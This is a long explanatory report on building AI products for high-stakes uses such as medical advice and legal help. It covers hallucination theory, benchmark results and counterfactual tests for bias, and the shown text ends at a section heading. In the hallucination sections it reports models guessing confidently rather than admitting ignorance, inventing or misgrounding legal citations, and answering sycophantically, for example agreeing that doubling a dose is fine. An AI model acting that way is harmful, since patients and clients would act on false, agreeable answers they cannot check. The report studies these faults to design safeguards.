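# Designing AI Products for High-Stakes Use: Hallucination, Bias and the Safeguards They Require

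## What makes a use of AI high-stakes

A generative language model is a computer program that writes text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing to learn which words tend to follow which, then trains it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. People now ask these models about symptoms, legal rights, money and benefits. In the United States, 29% of adults use AI for health information every month, up from about 17% two years earlier, according to a June poll by the health policy organisation KFF (2026).

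Hallucination and bias are the faults that matter most in high-stakes uses. A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a generative model produces. A system is biased when it systematically treats or serves groups of people differently and the facts of their cases do not justify the difference. The harm from either fault can range from minor to disastrous, depending largely on what someone uses the system for.

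### From model to product

People usually use an AI model through a product that a company has built around it. The product includes written instructions sent to the model with every question, a search step that fetches relevant documents or records (known as retrieval), a screen to type into, and often staff who take over some of the cases. PatientGPT, which the New Jersey hospital system Atlantic Health and the company K Health launched in August 2026, has all of these. *Atlantic Health and K Health Embed PatientGPT into MyChart* (Pennic, 2026) describes an assistant inside the portal where patients already see their records. It draws on each patient's medication list, chronic conditions and history, and keeps to decision pathways that clinicians have defined. When its assessment points to a need for care, the patient can book a same-day video visit, and the doctor receives the conversation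 beforehand. The article is a trade-press account of the launch and describes the product's design, but not how well it works.

Any high-stakes AI product involves three roles. The developer builds the model or the product, the deployer puts it to use, and an affected person is anyone whose interests the output affects. With PatientGPT, K Health is a developer, Atlantic Health is the deployer, and the patients are the affected persons. The affected person may not be the user. For example, a parent may ask about a child's fever, or a landlord may ask the product to rank tenants.

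### Four properties

A use of AI is high-stakes if a wrong output can seriously harm someone's health, liberty, finances, rights or safety. The definition applies to uses rather than models because the same model can suggest a film or a dose of medicine. How high the stakes are depends on four properties of the use.

The severity of the possible harm comes first because it determines whether a use can be high-stakes at all. If the worst an error can cause is something minor, such as a dull evening, the use is not high-stakes, no matter how many people are affected.

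The next property is whether anyone can undo the harm. Losing a kidney is permanent, unlike an overcharge, which a shop can refund. The European Union's AI Act lists criteria for adding new uses to its regulated category (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 7*). One is how easily an outcome can be corrected or reversed, and the Act never counts harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. That is too sweeping as a description of medicine, where many harms heal, but it has some merit as a rule for designers because nobody knows which harms will heal when an AI product gives its answer.

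The stakes also depend on whether the user can notice an error in time to limit the harm. Someone who takes too much paracetamol may feel well for most of a day, but the antidote works best within about eight hours, so the symptoms may reveal the mistake only after that window has passed. The AI Act's criteria include nothing quite like this, though they do cover whether a human can override the system and whether the people at risk have less knowledge or power than the organisation using it. Both affect the chance of catching a mistake.

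The last factor is the number of people exposed. A doctor's mistaken belief affects that doctor's own patients, but a model can repeat the same mistake to everyone who asks a similar question. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people bring health questions to ChatGPT each day. If one in a hundred of them received a seriously wrong answer (a rate chosen only for illustration), 400,000 people would be affected each day.

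These properties explain why the same error rate can be acceptable in one use and intolerable in another. If a film recommendation service and a dosing advice service each answer 10,000 requests a day and are wrong 1% of the time, each gives 100 wrong answers a day. The viewers find out within a quarter of an hour and lose very little by switching to something else. Some patients will spot the mistake because the number looks odd or the packet contradicts it, but the rest will take the dose. Even if only one in ten takes it, and only one in ten of those comes to serious harm, the service injures one person a day, or 365 a year. Viewers' complaints will also reach the film company quickly, whereas a patient who falls ill may never connect the illness with the answer, so the dosing service can keep making the same mistake without its operator finding out.

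A use is high-stakes because of how much harm an error could do, however rarely the system is wrong. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Risk levels* that risk under the AI Act combines the probability of harm with its severity. A better model lowers the probability, but a wrong answer to a dosing question is as dangerous as before. A product team therefore cannot take a use off its high-stakes list merely because a new model scores well.

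Whether a use of AI is high-stakes depends on its consequences, while "high-risk" is a legal category. Under the AI Act, a stand-alone system is high-risk if its intended purpose appears on a closed list. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how this test applies to each listed use. A use is often both high-stakes and high-risk, as with a chatbot that sorts people in a mental health crisis by urgency. But a chatbot that advises a tenant on how to answer an eviction notice isn't on the list, even though the tenant could lose their home if it gives the wrong deadline.

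### Two hard cases

A general-purpose chatbot can be put to high-stakes use even though it was not built for cardiology and most of what people type into it is harmless. Suppose someone writes at two in the morning that their chest has felt tight for an hour and asks whether it could be indigestion. If it is a heart attack, heart muscle is dying while they wait, and a reassuring answer may keep them in bed. They cannot notice the error because they cannot judge the symptom themselves. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, found that 25% said they use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. In OpenAI's own data, seven in ten health conversations took place outside normal clinic hours. When KFF (2026) polled adults in February and March, 58%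 of those who had used AI for advice on their physical health said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Roughly four in ten did not, though many of them presumably had nothing much wrong with them.

A product used mostly for low-stakes questions may also receive high-stakes ones, and it must use the message alone to distinguish them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which sets the terms for anyone using the company's Claude models, lists interpreting an individual's symptoms as a high-risk use but exempts general information, such as an explanation of how a condition works. This distinction is harder to apply than to write down. "What causes pain on the left side of the chest?" is worded as a general question, but the person asking may have the pain. The product could often find out by asking.

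High stakes alone are not a reason for an AI system to refuse to answer, because a refusal can also cause harm if it leads someone to delay care. OpenAI describes the case of Ayrin Santoso in San Francisco, whose mother in Indonesia had suddenly lost vision. The family blamed fatigue, but ChatGPT's answer pointed to a possible hypertensive crisis and stroke. A blood pressure reading supported this, and her mother went to hospital. OpenAI chose this story, so it doesn't show how often such answers are right.

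The other hard case is a use that looks low-risk but may cause a serious loss. Bundesnetzagentur lists customer service chatbots, along with spam filters and computer games, among the applications that present no particular risk, and that seems right for questions about opening hours or a late parcel. But an airline's chatbot might wrongly tell a customer that a discount for bereaved travellers can be claimed after the flight. The customer, who has no reason to doubt the answer, buys a full-price ticket and discovers the error only when the airline rejects the claim. The loss may be several hundred dollars, and whether that is serious depends on the customer's finances, which the chatbot has no information about.

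The case looks bad on three of the four properties: the loss can be serious for some people, they notice too late, and the same wrong answer can reach everyone who asks. Unlike with a wrong answer about chest pain, the deployer can undo the harm completely by paying the difference, as a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to do in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The question is therefore low-stakes for customers if the airline honours its chatbot's mistakes, but high-stakes for poorer customers if it doesn't. In health care, payment usually can't undo the harm, so the safeguards have to work before it occurs.

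### Who is in a position to catch an error

Whether users can notice a mistake depends a good deal on who they are. People can be in one of three positions in relation to an AI system's output, and each position requires different protection.

A professional who can check an AI's output has the training to recognise a wrong answer and the authority to discard it. Doctors who edit AI drafts of replies to their patients are in this position. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of such drafts, reports that clinicians in live trials nearly always had to edit them before sending. But professionals who can check do not always do so. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* describes a hypothetical junior doctor in a busy emergency department who enters a patient's unusual chest pain into a chatbot, which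 lists muscle pain and anxiety as the most likely causes. The doctor knows enough to question this answer but is in a hurry, and puts off the blood test that would have shown a heart attack.

Members of the public usually cannot check a chatbot's answer, and its style does not help them judge it. The patient safety organisation ECRI, which put chatbot misuse at the top of its 2026 list of health technology hazards, notes in *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* that the responses are "human-like and expert-sounding". User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence of quality. Of the chatbot health users in Pew's survey, 47% called the information extremely or very helpful and 48% somewhat helpful, but people who could judge the answers would have had less need to ask. Some users also have no doctor to ask for a second opinion. Among people who had used AI for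 health, KFF found that 19% gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, rising to 32% of those with household incomes under $40,000. The people most likely to have a wrong answer go uncorrected therefore include some who used a chatbot because seeing a provider cost too much.

The remaining position is that of a person whose case someone else decides with the system's help. For example, a lender reads a credit assessment, an employer reads a ranking of applicants, or a benefits office reads a finding on eligibility. The borrower, applicant or claimant never sees the output, so they cannot catch a false statement in it, however careful they are. A refusal letter may not even mention that software was involved. A warning that "AI can make mistakes" doesn't help them, because it appears on the decision-maker's screen.

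Anthropic's policy covers both advice given to a person and decisions made about them. In both cases, a qualified person with the authority to change the output must review it before anyone relies on it, and the individual must be told that AI was involved. The policy relaxes the review for some decisions that go wholly in the individual's favour, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a benefit. This exception makes sense because a mistaken approval may cost the insurer money but does not hurt the claimant. Reviewers therefore see mainly refusals, where an error does the most damage to the person concerned.

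### The clinic assistant

An example with numbers makes it possible to work out what a given safeguard would achieve. Picture a large clinic whose patients write in through a portal. A product, here called the clinic assistant, reads each message together with the patient's record and the clinic's own guidance, and drafts an answer. The assistant is invented and so are its figures:

- 10,000 patient messages arrive each day.
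- 200 of the draft answers contain a material error, meaning one that could change what the patient does or what care the patient gets.
- 100 of the messages describe an emergency, whether or not the patient realises it.

The clinic is the deployer, the company that sells it the assistant is the developer, and the patients are the affected persons. The patients' position depends on how the clinic uses the assistant. If the clinic sends drafts straight to patients, each patient is a member of the public with an answer they cannot check. If nurses read the drafts first, each patient gets an answer that a professional has reviewed. If the assistant also sorts the nurses' queue by urgency, it helps decide who waits, and patients at the bottom will never know why they were placed there.

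Real products of this kind have had worse figures, though under conditions that make comparison difficult. In *The effect of using a large language model*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, draft replies to 100 simulated questions from cancer patients. Six radiation oncologists rated 26 cases each, for a total of 156 ratings. In 11 of these (7.1%), the doctor thought the draft posed a risk of severe harm if sent unedited, and in one (0.6%), a risk of death. Cancer patients' questions are riskier to answer than a general clinic's messages, and the model is now old, so the percentages are of little use for judging products on sale today. It is more useful to know that most of the harmful drafts misjudged or misstated how urgent the situation was, and that gaps in medical knowledge were less often to blame.

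The clinic's assistant is wrong in 2% of drafts. If the errors fell evenly, 2 of the 100 emergencies each day would get a wrong draft, about 730 a year. But if the model is weakest on urgency, the errors will not fall evenly. If it is wrong in 10% of emergencies, 10 emergencies a day get a wrong draft, or 3,650 a year. The other 9,900 messages account for the remaining 190 daily errors, a rate of 1.9%. The overall error rate is 2% in both cases, so a clinic that tracked only that number could not tell them apart.

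## What hallucination is and why it persists

To reduce the 200 material errors that the clinic assistant makes each day, its developer has to know what kinds of error they are. Many will be hallucinations, which are plausible statements that are false or unsupported. A hallucination is a factual error if it contradicts facts about the world, as when the assistant tells a patient that a drug is safe in pregnancy and it isn't. It is a faithfulness error if it contradicts or goes beyond the document or conversation in the model's input, as when the assistant writes that a patient gave up smoking in 2019 and the record doesn't mention smoking.

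A statement can be faithful to its source without being true, and the reverse is also possible. If a patient's record lists the wrong dose of a blood thinner and the assistant copies it exactly, the draft is faithful but false. If the assistant adds that the patient has diabetes, which no document mentions, the draft is unfaithful even if the diagnosis happens to be true. Comparing drafts with the record will catch the unsupported diagnosis but not the wrong dose, so a clinic also needs a way to find errors in its records.

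Researchers define hallucination differently. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use a common distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, and extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or external reality. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) count an output as hallucinated only if neither the model's training nor the documents in its input support it. This definition excludes faulty arithmetic and searches that return irrelevant documents, though an arithmetic error can still give a patient the wrong dose. Two published hallucination rates can therefore differ only because the researchers counted different things.

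### From invented sources to omissions

Some of the best-known examples of invented sources come from lawyers. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) describes a sanctions order of more than $110,000 against US attorneys who submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. A public tracker counted 1,598 US court cases with AI-fabricated citations as of June 2026, about eight times as many as a year before. However, Stanford researchers found that the newest models almost never invent references, according to *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (Губайловский), a news report in Russian. Both findings may be right, since courts catch these citations some time after lawyers file them, and many lawyers presumably use older models.

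A real source that does not support the claim is harder to catch than an invented case, because a search for the invented case finds nothing. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) uses the term "misgrounding" for this fault in legal systems, where a model cites a genuine case for a ruling that the court never made. Suppose a tenant's adviser looks up such a case. The case exists and its name and year are correct, so the adviser may read no further before telling the tenant to withhold rent. Fan and colleagues give a milder example, in which a model cited the right paper for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but described the questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge. A reader would have to open the paper to learn that it requires answers that do not change over time.

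Unsupported details are a particular danger in summaries, such as notes drafted by tools that listen to medical consultations. A patient might mention taking "something for blood pressure" and the note might read "lisinopril 10 mg daily". The drug and dose are both common, so the entry looks right to a doctor signing notes at the end of the day. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026), a survey of 30 studies, mentions that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, wrote fluent, fabricated prescriptions when researchers gave it incomplete clinical prompts. GPT-3 is far too old to indicate an error rate for today's note-taking tools, but the example shows how a model can invent details when its input is incomplete.

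An error like this also becomes harder to detect once it enters the record. The note was unfaithful to the conversation, but when the clinic assistant reads it a month later and tells the patient to keep taking lisinopril, that advice is faithful to the record, so checking it against the record will reveal no error. If the clinic has deleted the recording, nobody can check the note against what the patient said either.

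The same tool might instead write an accurate note that leaves out the patient's remark that penicillin once made their throat swell. The conversation supports every sentence in the note, yet the next doctor may prescribe penicillin. Strictly, this is not a hallucination, because a hallucination is a statement and the note contains no statement about penicillin. But "No known allergies" would be a faithfulness error, and listing only latex under "Allergies" would be nearly as bad, because most doctors would assume the list was complete.

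Whatever they are called, omissions need their own test. Fan and colleagues compute a hallucination rate with a program that splits answers into claims, looks for evidence on each one, and divides the number of hallucinated claims by the number it could check. An answer that omits its most important warning can still have a hallucination rate of zero. To find the missing penicillin reaction, a checker has to start from the conversation, list what a safe note must contain, and look for each item. A developer who works only on reducing unsupported statements may make omissions more common, since the easiest way to avoid such statements is to write less.

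### Why training produces false statements

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues explain mathematically how hallucinations arise in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. They prove that pretraining pushes a model towards some false statements even if the text contains no errors.

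The proof connects writing with a task that seems easier, which is judging whether a finished text is valid. Every plausible text that a model might write is either valid or an error. In a test of this judgment, half of the items are valid texts from the same source as the training data, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can act as the judge because it assigns a probability to every text. A text counts as valid if its probability is above one divided by the number of possible errors.

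The judge accepts an error only if the model gives it a probability above the cut-off. Errors together make up half of the test, and each one's share of the test is half the cut-off. The model therefore writes any error the judge accepts at least twice as often as that error appears in the test.

Now suppose the judge rejects valid texts, because the model gives each of them a probability below the cut-off. Pretraining tends to make models calibrated, which here means that the model gives the whole group of below-cut-off texts about as much probability as the group has in the training source. The valid texts in the group cannot absorb all of it, since each one is below the cut-off and there are few of them compared with the errors. The remaining probability goes to errors, and the model will write some of them. Adding the two cases together gives the theorem:

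error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (number of valid texts ÷ number of errors) − calibration gap

For birthdays, the subtractions are small. Each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the correct date and "I don't know", so the middle term is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. If a model misjudges 10% of the birthday statements in the test, it will write false ones at least about 19.5% of the time, minus any calibration gap.

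Models make the most errors on facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from the regularities in a large sample of text, but it can't infer a person's birthday from other facts about them. In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since he was born in the autumn.

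According to the *Nature* paper, the hallucination rate for facts like these is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. One-off facts matter because their share indicates how much the training data missed, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating the unseen part of a population. For example, a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can expect to meet more new ones. When people ask about facts missing from the training data, a calibrated model cannot decline to answer much more often than refusals appear in its training text, so it makes up answers.

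The 20% minimum holds only for large amounts of data, because the full formula subtracts terms that shrink as the data grow. With perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate in the birthday case is about 8% for a million training examples and about 18% for a hundred million. The bound can't be raised much, since Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can have an error rate close to the share of one-off facts.

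The theorems rest on assumptions that real training does not meet exactly. They assume that the training text contains no errors, whereas the internet has plenty, which would normally make hallucination worse. The result on one-off facts also assumes that each question has a single correct answer that is random and unrelated to every other answer. The most important assumption for a product team is that the model has the calibration that pretraining produces, which later training often undoes. The bounds therefore apply to pretrained models rather than finished products, and a team cannot use them to calculate the clinic assistant's error rate.

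Facts that appear only once in the training data also don't explain every hallucination. Most published works are mentioned many times, on web pages, in CVs and in other papers, so few references should fall into this group. Yet invented references were a prominent fault of earlier models. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself may be the problem, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

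### Why guessing pays

Developers train their models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false statements. This helps, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it doesn't help enough because of how developers score the models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even an unlikely guess scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, for example, averages a tenth of a point. Developers who choose between versions of a model by accuracy will therefore tend to choose the one that guesses.

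Results from two OpenAI models show how misleading this can be. Kalai and colleagues tested both models on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. The last column, correct minus wrong, is calculated from their figures.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues also reviewed ten influential tests and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even under WildBench's grading instructions, an honest "I don't know" can score below a fair answer that contains some hallucinations. As a remedy, they propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question.

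If models guess because guessing is rewarded, they may show internal signs of lacking information when they do it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for such signs in ten small open models, using questions with no definite answer and questions whose supporting text was missing or incomplete. Just before a model produced its first word, they compared the highest score for a word that begins an answer with the highest score for a word that begins a reply like "I don't know". The difference between the two scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance, yet the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones (range 11% to 41%). Nguyen and colleagues call this a failure of control rather than of knowledge. The result fits the idea that training rewards guessing, but the experiment can't show that those rewards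 caused the habit, and the largest models may behave differently.

Accuracy tests create bad incentives, and so do the human ratings that developers use to train models. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* cites research showing that training on these ratings has encouraged sycophancy, in which a model puts agreeing with the user ahead of the truth. A patient who writes "it's fine to double my dose tonight, isn't it?" could get a false yes from a model that would have answered a neutral question correctly. Better scoring of accuracy tests would not necessarily fix this.

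### How often current models hallucinate

The research firm Artificial Analysis runs a test that does penalise guessing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which has 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in six fields, including health and law. The questions are meant to be hard for anyone but an expert. The models get no documents and no search tool, and the testers tell them to answer only if they are confident. A grading model then marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main measures are:

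net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, counting only the questions it failed to answer correctly. This differs from the share of the model's answers that are wrong.

Scores have risen fast. In the 2025 paper, Claude 4.1 Opus came first with a net score of 4.8, and only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Artificial Analysis' current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026 and omits questions that had become too easy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads it with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%.

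The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so the model answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly (79 − 67). It did not answer 21% of them correctly, so its hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57%, although rounding in the published figures means it could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. Two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest rates, at 4% each.

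Fable 5.2 answers many questions correctly and usually guesses at the rest, while the two Gemini models almost never guess. According to Voss, Gemini 4 Carbon answers at least 45% of the questions correctly. If the figure is exactly 45%, it answers about 2% of all questions wrongly, compared with 12% for Fable, and leaves roughly half without a full answer. A student revising for an exam might well prefer Fable. For a clinic, the choice depends on whether someone is available to handle the questions the model declines.

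A low hallucination rate does not by itself make a model useful. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, and Jackson and colleagues note that its net score of zero would have put it fourth in their original ranking.

The test is closed-book, so it measures what a model can recall, whereas the clinic assistant can work from the patient's record and the clinic's guidance. Search helps greatly with simple questions. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with web search. Their own benchmark is harder, with 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research and coding, and follow-up questions from a second model that plays the user. Outside coding, the model under test must cite sources, and the checking program reads the full text of those sources where it can. Claude Opus 4.5,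 the best model they tested, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports a hallucination rate of 38.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with search.

These high rates come from deliberately difficult questions and models about a year old, so they don't predict how often a product today would hallucinate. The checking program was also imperfect, agreeing with human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, in a sample of only ten answers. Still, the models hallucinated often even when they could look things up, and many of the remaining errors were citations of real sources that did not support the claim. A closed-book test cannot detect those errors because it gives the model no source to misreport. Artificial Analysis has a separate test of legal work that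 can catch some of them. It checks each deliverable against the source documents and gives no credit if it finds a material hallucination.

The closed-book result matters when a search finds nothing. Suppose 200 of the clinic's 10,000 daily messages depend on a fact that is in neither the record nor the guidance, and that the model doesn't know. If the model behaved as Fable 5.2 did in the test, it would answer about 114 of them wrongly, compared with 8 at the Gemini models' rate. Real patients' questions differ from quiz questions, and instructions in the product can change how often a model declines, so a clinic would have to measure this for itself. But the gap is large enough that a team choosing a model should look at more than accuracy.

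### Is hallucination inevitable?

Some theorists have proved results that seem to make hallucination unavoidable. According to the summary of this work in Kalai and colleagues' 2025 preprint, any model that generalises beyond its training data will, for broad classes of languages, either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues themselves view hallucination as an unintended result of how developers train and evaluate models, not as inherent in them.

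The two positions differ less than they seem to. The proofs show that a model must give up some breadth to avoid false statements. They don't show that every model must hallucinate, since a program that replies "I don't know" to everything never does. Losing breadth is a serious drawback for a general chatbot that people expect to answer anything. But the clinic assistant doesn't need to know strangers' birthdays or obscure case law, and it can pass a hard question to a nurse, so the proofs do little to excuse its errors.

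The Gemini figures also support the incentive view, since they show that a capable model can mostly refrain from guessing when testers ask it to. The remedy still has not been tested directly. Kalai and colleagues show that common scoring rules reward guessing, but they did not train models under different rules to see whether those models hallucinate less.

Better incentives would probably still leave some errors. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best score on Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which measures how often models get easy questions right every time, is 92.4%. When a model fails an easy question only some of the time, or misreports a document in its input, the cause is probably not a missing fact. Hallucination rates will probably keep falling, but a product for high-stakes use should not depend on their reaching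 zero.

### Why a wrong answer looks right

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund that it said traded on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and a reader could not have told this from the wording.

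The theory of pretraining helps to explain why hallucinations are hard to detect. Grammar, spelling and a professional tone follow patterns, so a model learns them almost perfectly, but one-off facts follow no pattern. Careless prose from a human writer often suggests careless facts, whereas a language model writes equally well whether or not it has the facts. Its guesses also tend to be specific, because an answer like "some time in the autumn" earns no marks on a test that asks for a date. Fan and colleagues likewise describe such errors as difficult for users to detect, although they did not test this on users.

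A product should therefore never rely on someone noticing that an answer sounds wrong. If the clinic assistant drafts "take one 5 mg tablet twice a day" and the prescription is for one tablet a day, the draft sounds as plausible as a correct one. A nurse who sees only the draft can check it only against memory, so the screen should show the prescription beside the draft.

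## How bias differs from hallucination and how it is found

A nurse who sees the prescription beside the draft can catch a wrong dose but cannot detect bias from that screen. For example, a patient might write to the clinic assistant in Hindi about two weeks of headache and blurred vision, and the draft might recommend booking an appointment. The advice is defensible, and every statement in it may be true. But the assistant may tell people who describe the same symptoms in English to go to the emergency room, and neither the patient nor the nurse has those answers to compare.

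A hallucination is a fault in one answer, so anyone with the right evidence can find it by checking that answer. Bias is an unjustified difference between groups, so it usually shows only when someone compares many answers. A patient sees only one answer. A nurse who reads hundreds of drafts a week can compare them, but the patients differ in so many ways that a pattern would be very hard to notice.

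Some bias is visible in a single answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of demographic bias in clinical models, warns that a model may add assumptions about a patient's lifestyle or sensitivity to pain even when its final answer stays the same. A nurse could spot and delete such a remark, but deleting it would not make the model's recommendations more equal.

### Three forms of bias

A system can make different recommendations for similar cases, as when two patients report the same chest pain and only one is advised to get an electrocardiogram (ECG). It can also make more errors for one group than for another, even if no case in one group matches a case in the other. And it can serve people worse because of their language, dialect or writing style.

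The forms overlap, as an experiment with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash shows. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described the same 38-year-old patient to the model in six languages, 30 times in each. The symptoms were headache, worsening vision and morning nausea, which can mean anything from a tension headache to dangerous pressure in the skull. The model's average severity rating was 7.7 to 8.0 out of 10 in every language, yet the model recommended the emergency room in 30% of the English and Arabic runs and in none of the Hindi or Japanese ones.

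Wong argues that the model infers a country from the language and applies that country's medical habits. When an English prompt placed the patient in Tokyo, the emergency rate fell from 30% to 6.7%. Advice to try a clinic first may suit someone in Tokyo but not a Japanese speaker in San Francisco. The experiment covers one model and one set of symptoms, and Wong had no doctors' answers to show which rate was right.

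A model's performance can depend on the user's fluency as well as their language. In simulated consultations in *MedRoundsQA* (2026), models diagnosed patients less accurately when they wrote in broken language, even though the clinical content was the same. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) reports that older models did worst for people who had little formal education and were also not native speakers of English.

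Models probably learn much of this bias from people. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a study of emergency patients with similar pain scores in which 45% of the women and 56% of the men received an opioid. A model trained on text from a health system with this disparity may reproduce it.

### The counterfactual test

Testers usually check whether a model treats like cases differently by running a counterfactual test. They write a case, make copies that differ only in how they describe the person, give each copy to the model and compare the answers. One case in Young and Matthews' pain audit describes a 38-year-old with sudden flank pain, a heart rate of 104 and blood in the urine. The patient is a Black woman in one copy and a White man in another. Because every other word is the same, the medical facts cannot explain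 a consistent difference in the answers.

The difference has to be consistent because models also give different answers to the same input. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, ran identical cases ten times each and found that a clinical agent's decisions differed in 8.7% of the pairs of runs. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. A tester needs to know this noise level before attributing a changed answer to the patient's description.

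Even then, counting changed answers is a poor way to find bias. Suppose a model sends 10% of one group to the emergency room and 20% of another, for the same symptoms. The chance that a pair of answers differs is:

(0.10 × 0.80) + (0.20 × 0.90) = 26%

The noise level is 18% for the first group (2 × 0.10 × 0.90) and 32% for the second (2 × 0.20 × 0.80), which averages 25%. The second group goes to the emergency room twice as often, but the share of changed answers is only one percentage point above the noise. In general, as Bellibatlu and colleagues show, a real difference between groups raises the share of changed answers by only the square of that difference, here 0.10² or 0.01. The tester should instead count how many changes go in each direction.

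*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) audited the use of AI in emergency triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. It used 9,346 pairs of cases built from a Boston hospital's records, with only the patient's gender and first name changed within each pair. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the two versions different urgency ratings in 12.0% of pairs, and the woman got the less urgent rating 2.15 times as often as the man. Among chest pain cases, the woman got the less urgent rating in 91 pairs and the man in 10. When the researchers removed name, age and gender, the ratings still differed in 11.9% of pairs, but the differences fell equally on women and men, so the bias against women had disappeared. The two versions should then have been almost identical, so most of the differences in both tests were probably noise.

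The result also depends on how the tester signals the group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that different cues for the same group led to different average outcomes. A model may respond more cautiously to a stated race than to a name. Real patients often state neither, but research suggests that models can infer a writer's identity from a few word choices, according to *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025). Finding no bias with names is therefore weak evidence that a model will show none with dialect.

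### Omar and colleagues' test of nine models

The best-known counterfactual test in medicine appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs. The models had to judge how urgent each case was, what tests and treatment the patient needed, and whether to order a mental health assessment. The researchers compared each model's answers with doctors' judgments and with its answer to the same case without the patient's background.

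The largest differences concerned mental health. According to the abstract, quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025), the models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as was clinically indicated. They also recommended CT and MRI scans significantly more often for high-income patients, while patients with low or middle incomes often got basic tests or none. These differences persisted after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, since some comparisons will look significant by chance.

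*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and smaller version of the study, gives results for individual models. The nine models answered questions about 500 cases with 23 backgrounds, for a total of 432,000 answers. The examples below compare the answers for a group with those for the version that gave no background.

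| Decision | Models with significant differences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health assessment | 9 of 9 | GPT-4o: 73.3% more likely for homeless patients |
| Treatment | 7 of 9 | Phi-3.5-mini: score 13.6% higher for homeless patients |
| Testing | 4 of 9 | Qwen-2-72B: score 7.4% higher for high-income patients |
| Triage | 2 of 9 | Gemma-2-9B: urgency score 3.0% higher for homeless patients |

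The effects on triage were small, and they made homeless and Black patients seem more urgent. But extra care does not always help. A patient with a physical illness may gain nothing from a psychiatric referral, and may lose time if staff look for a psychiatric cause.

### What tests of newer models have found

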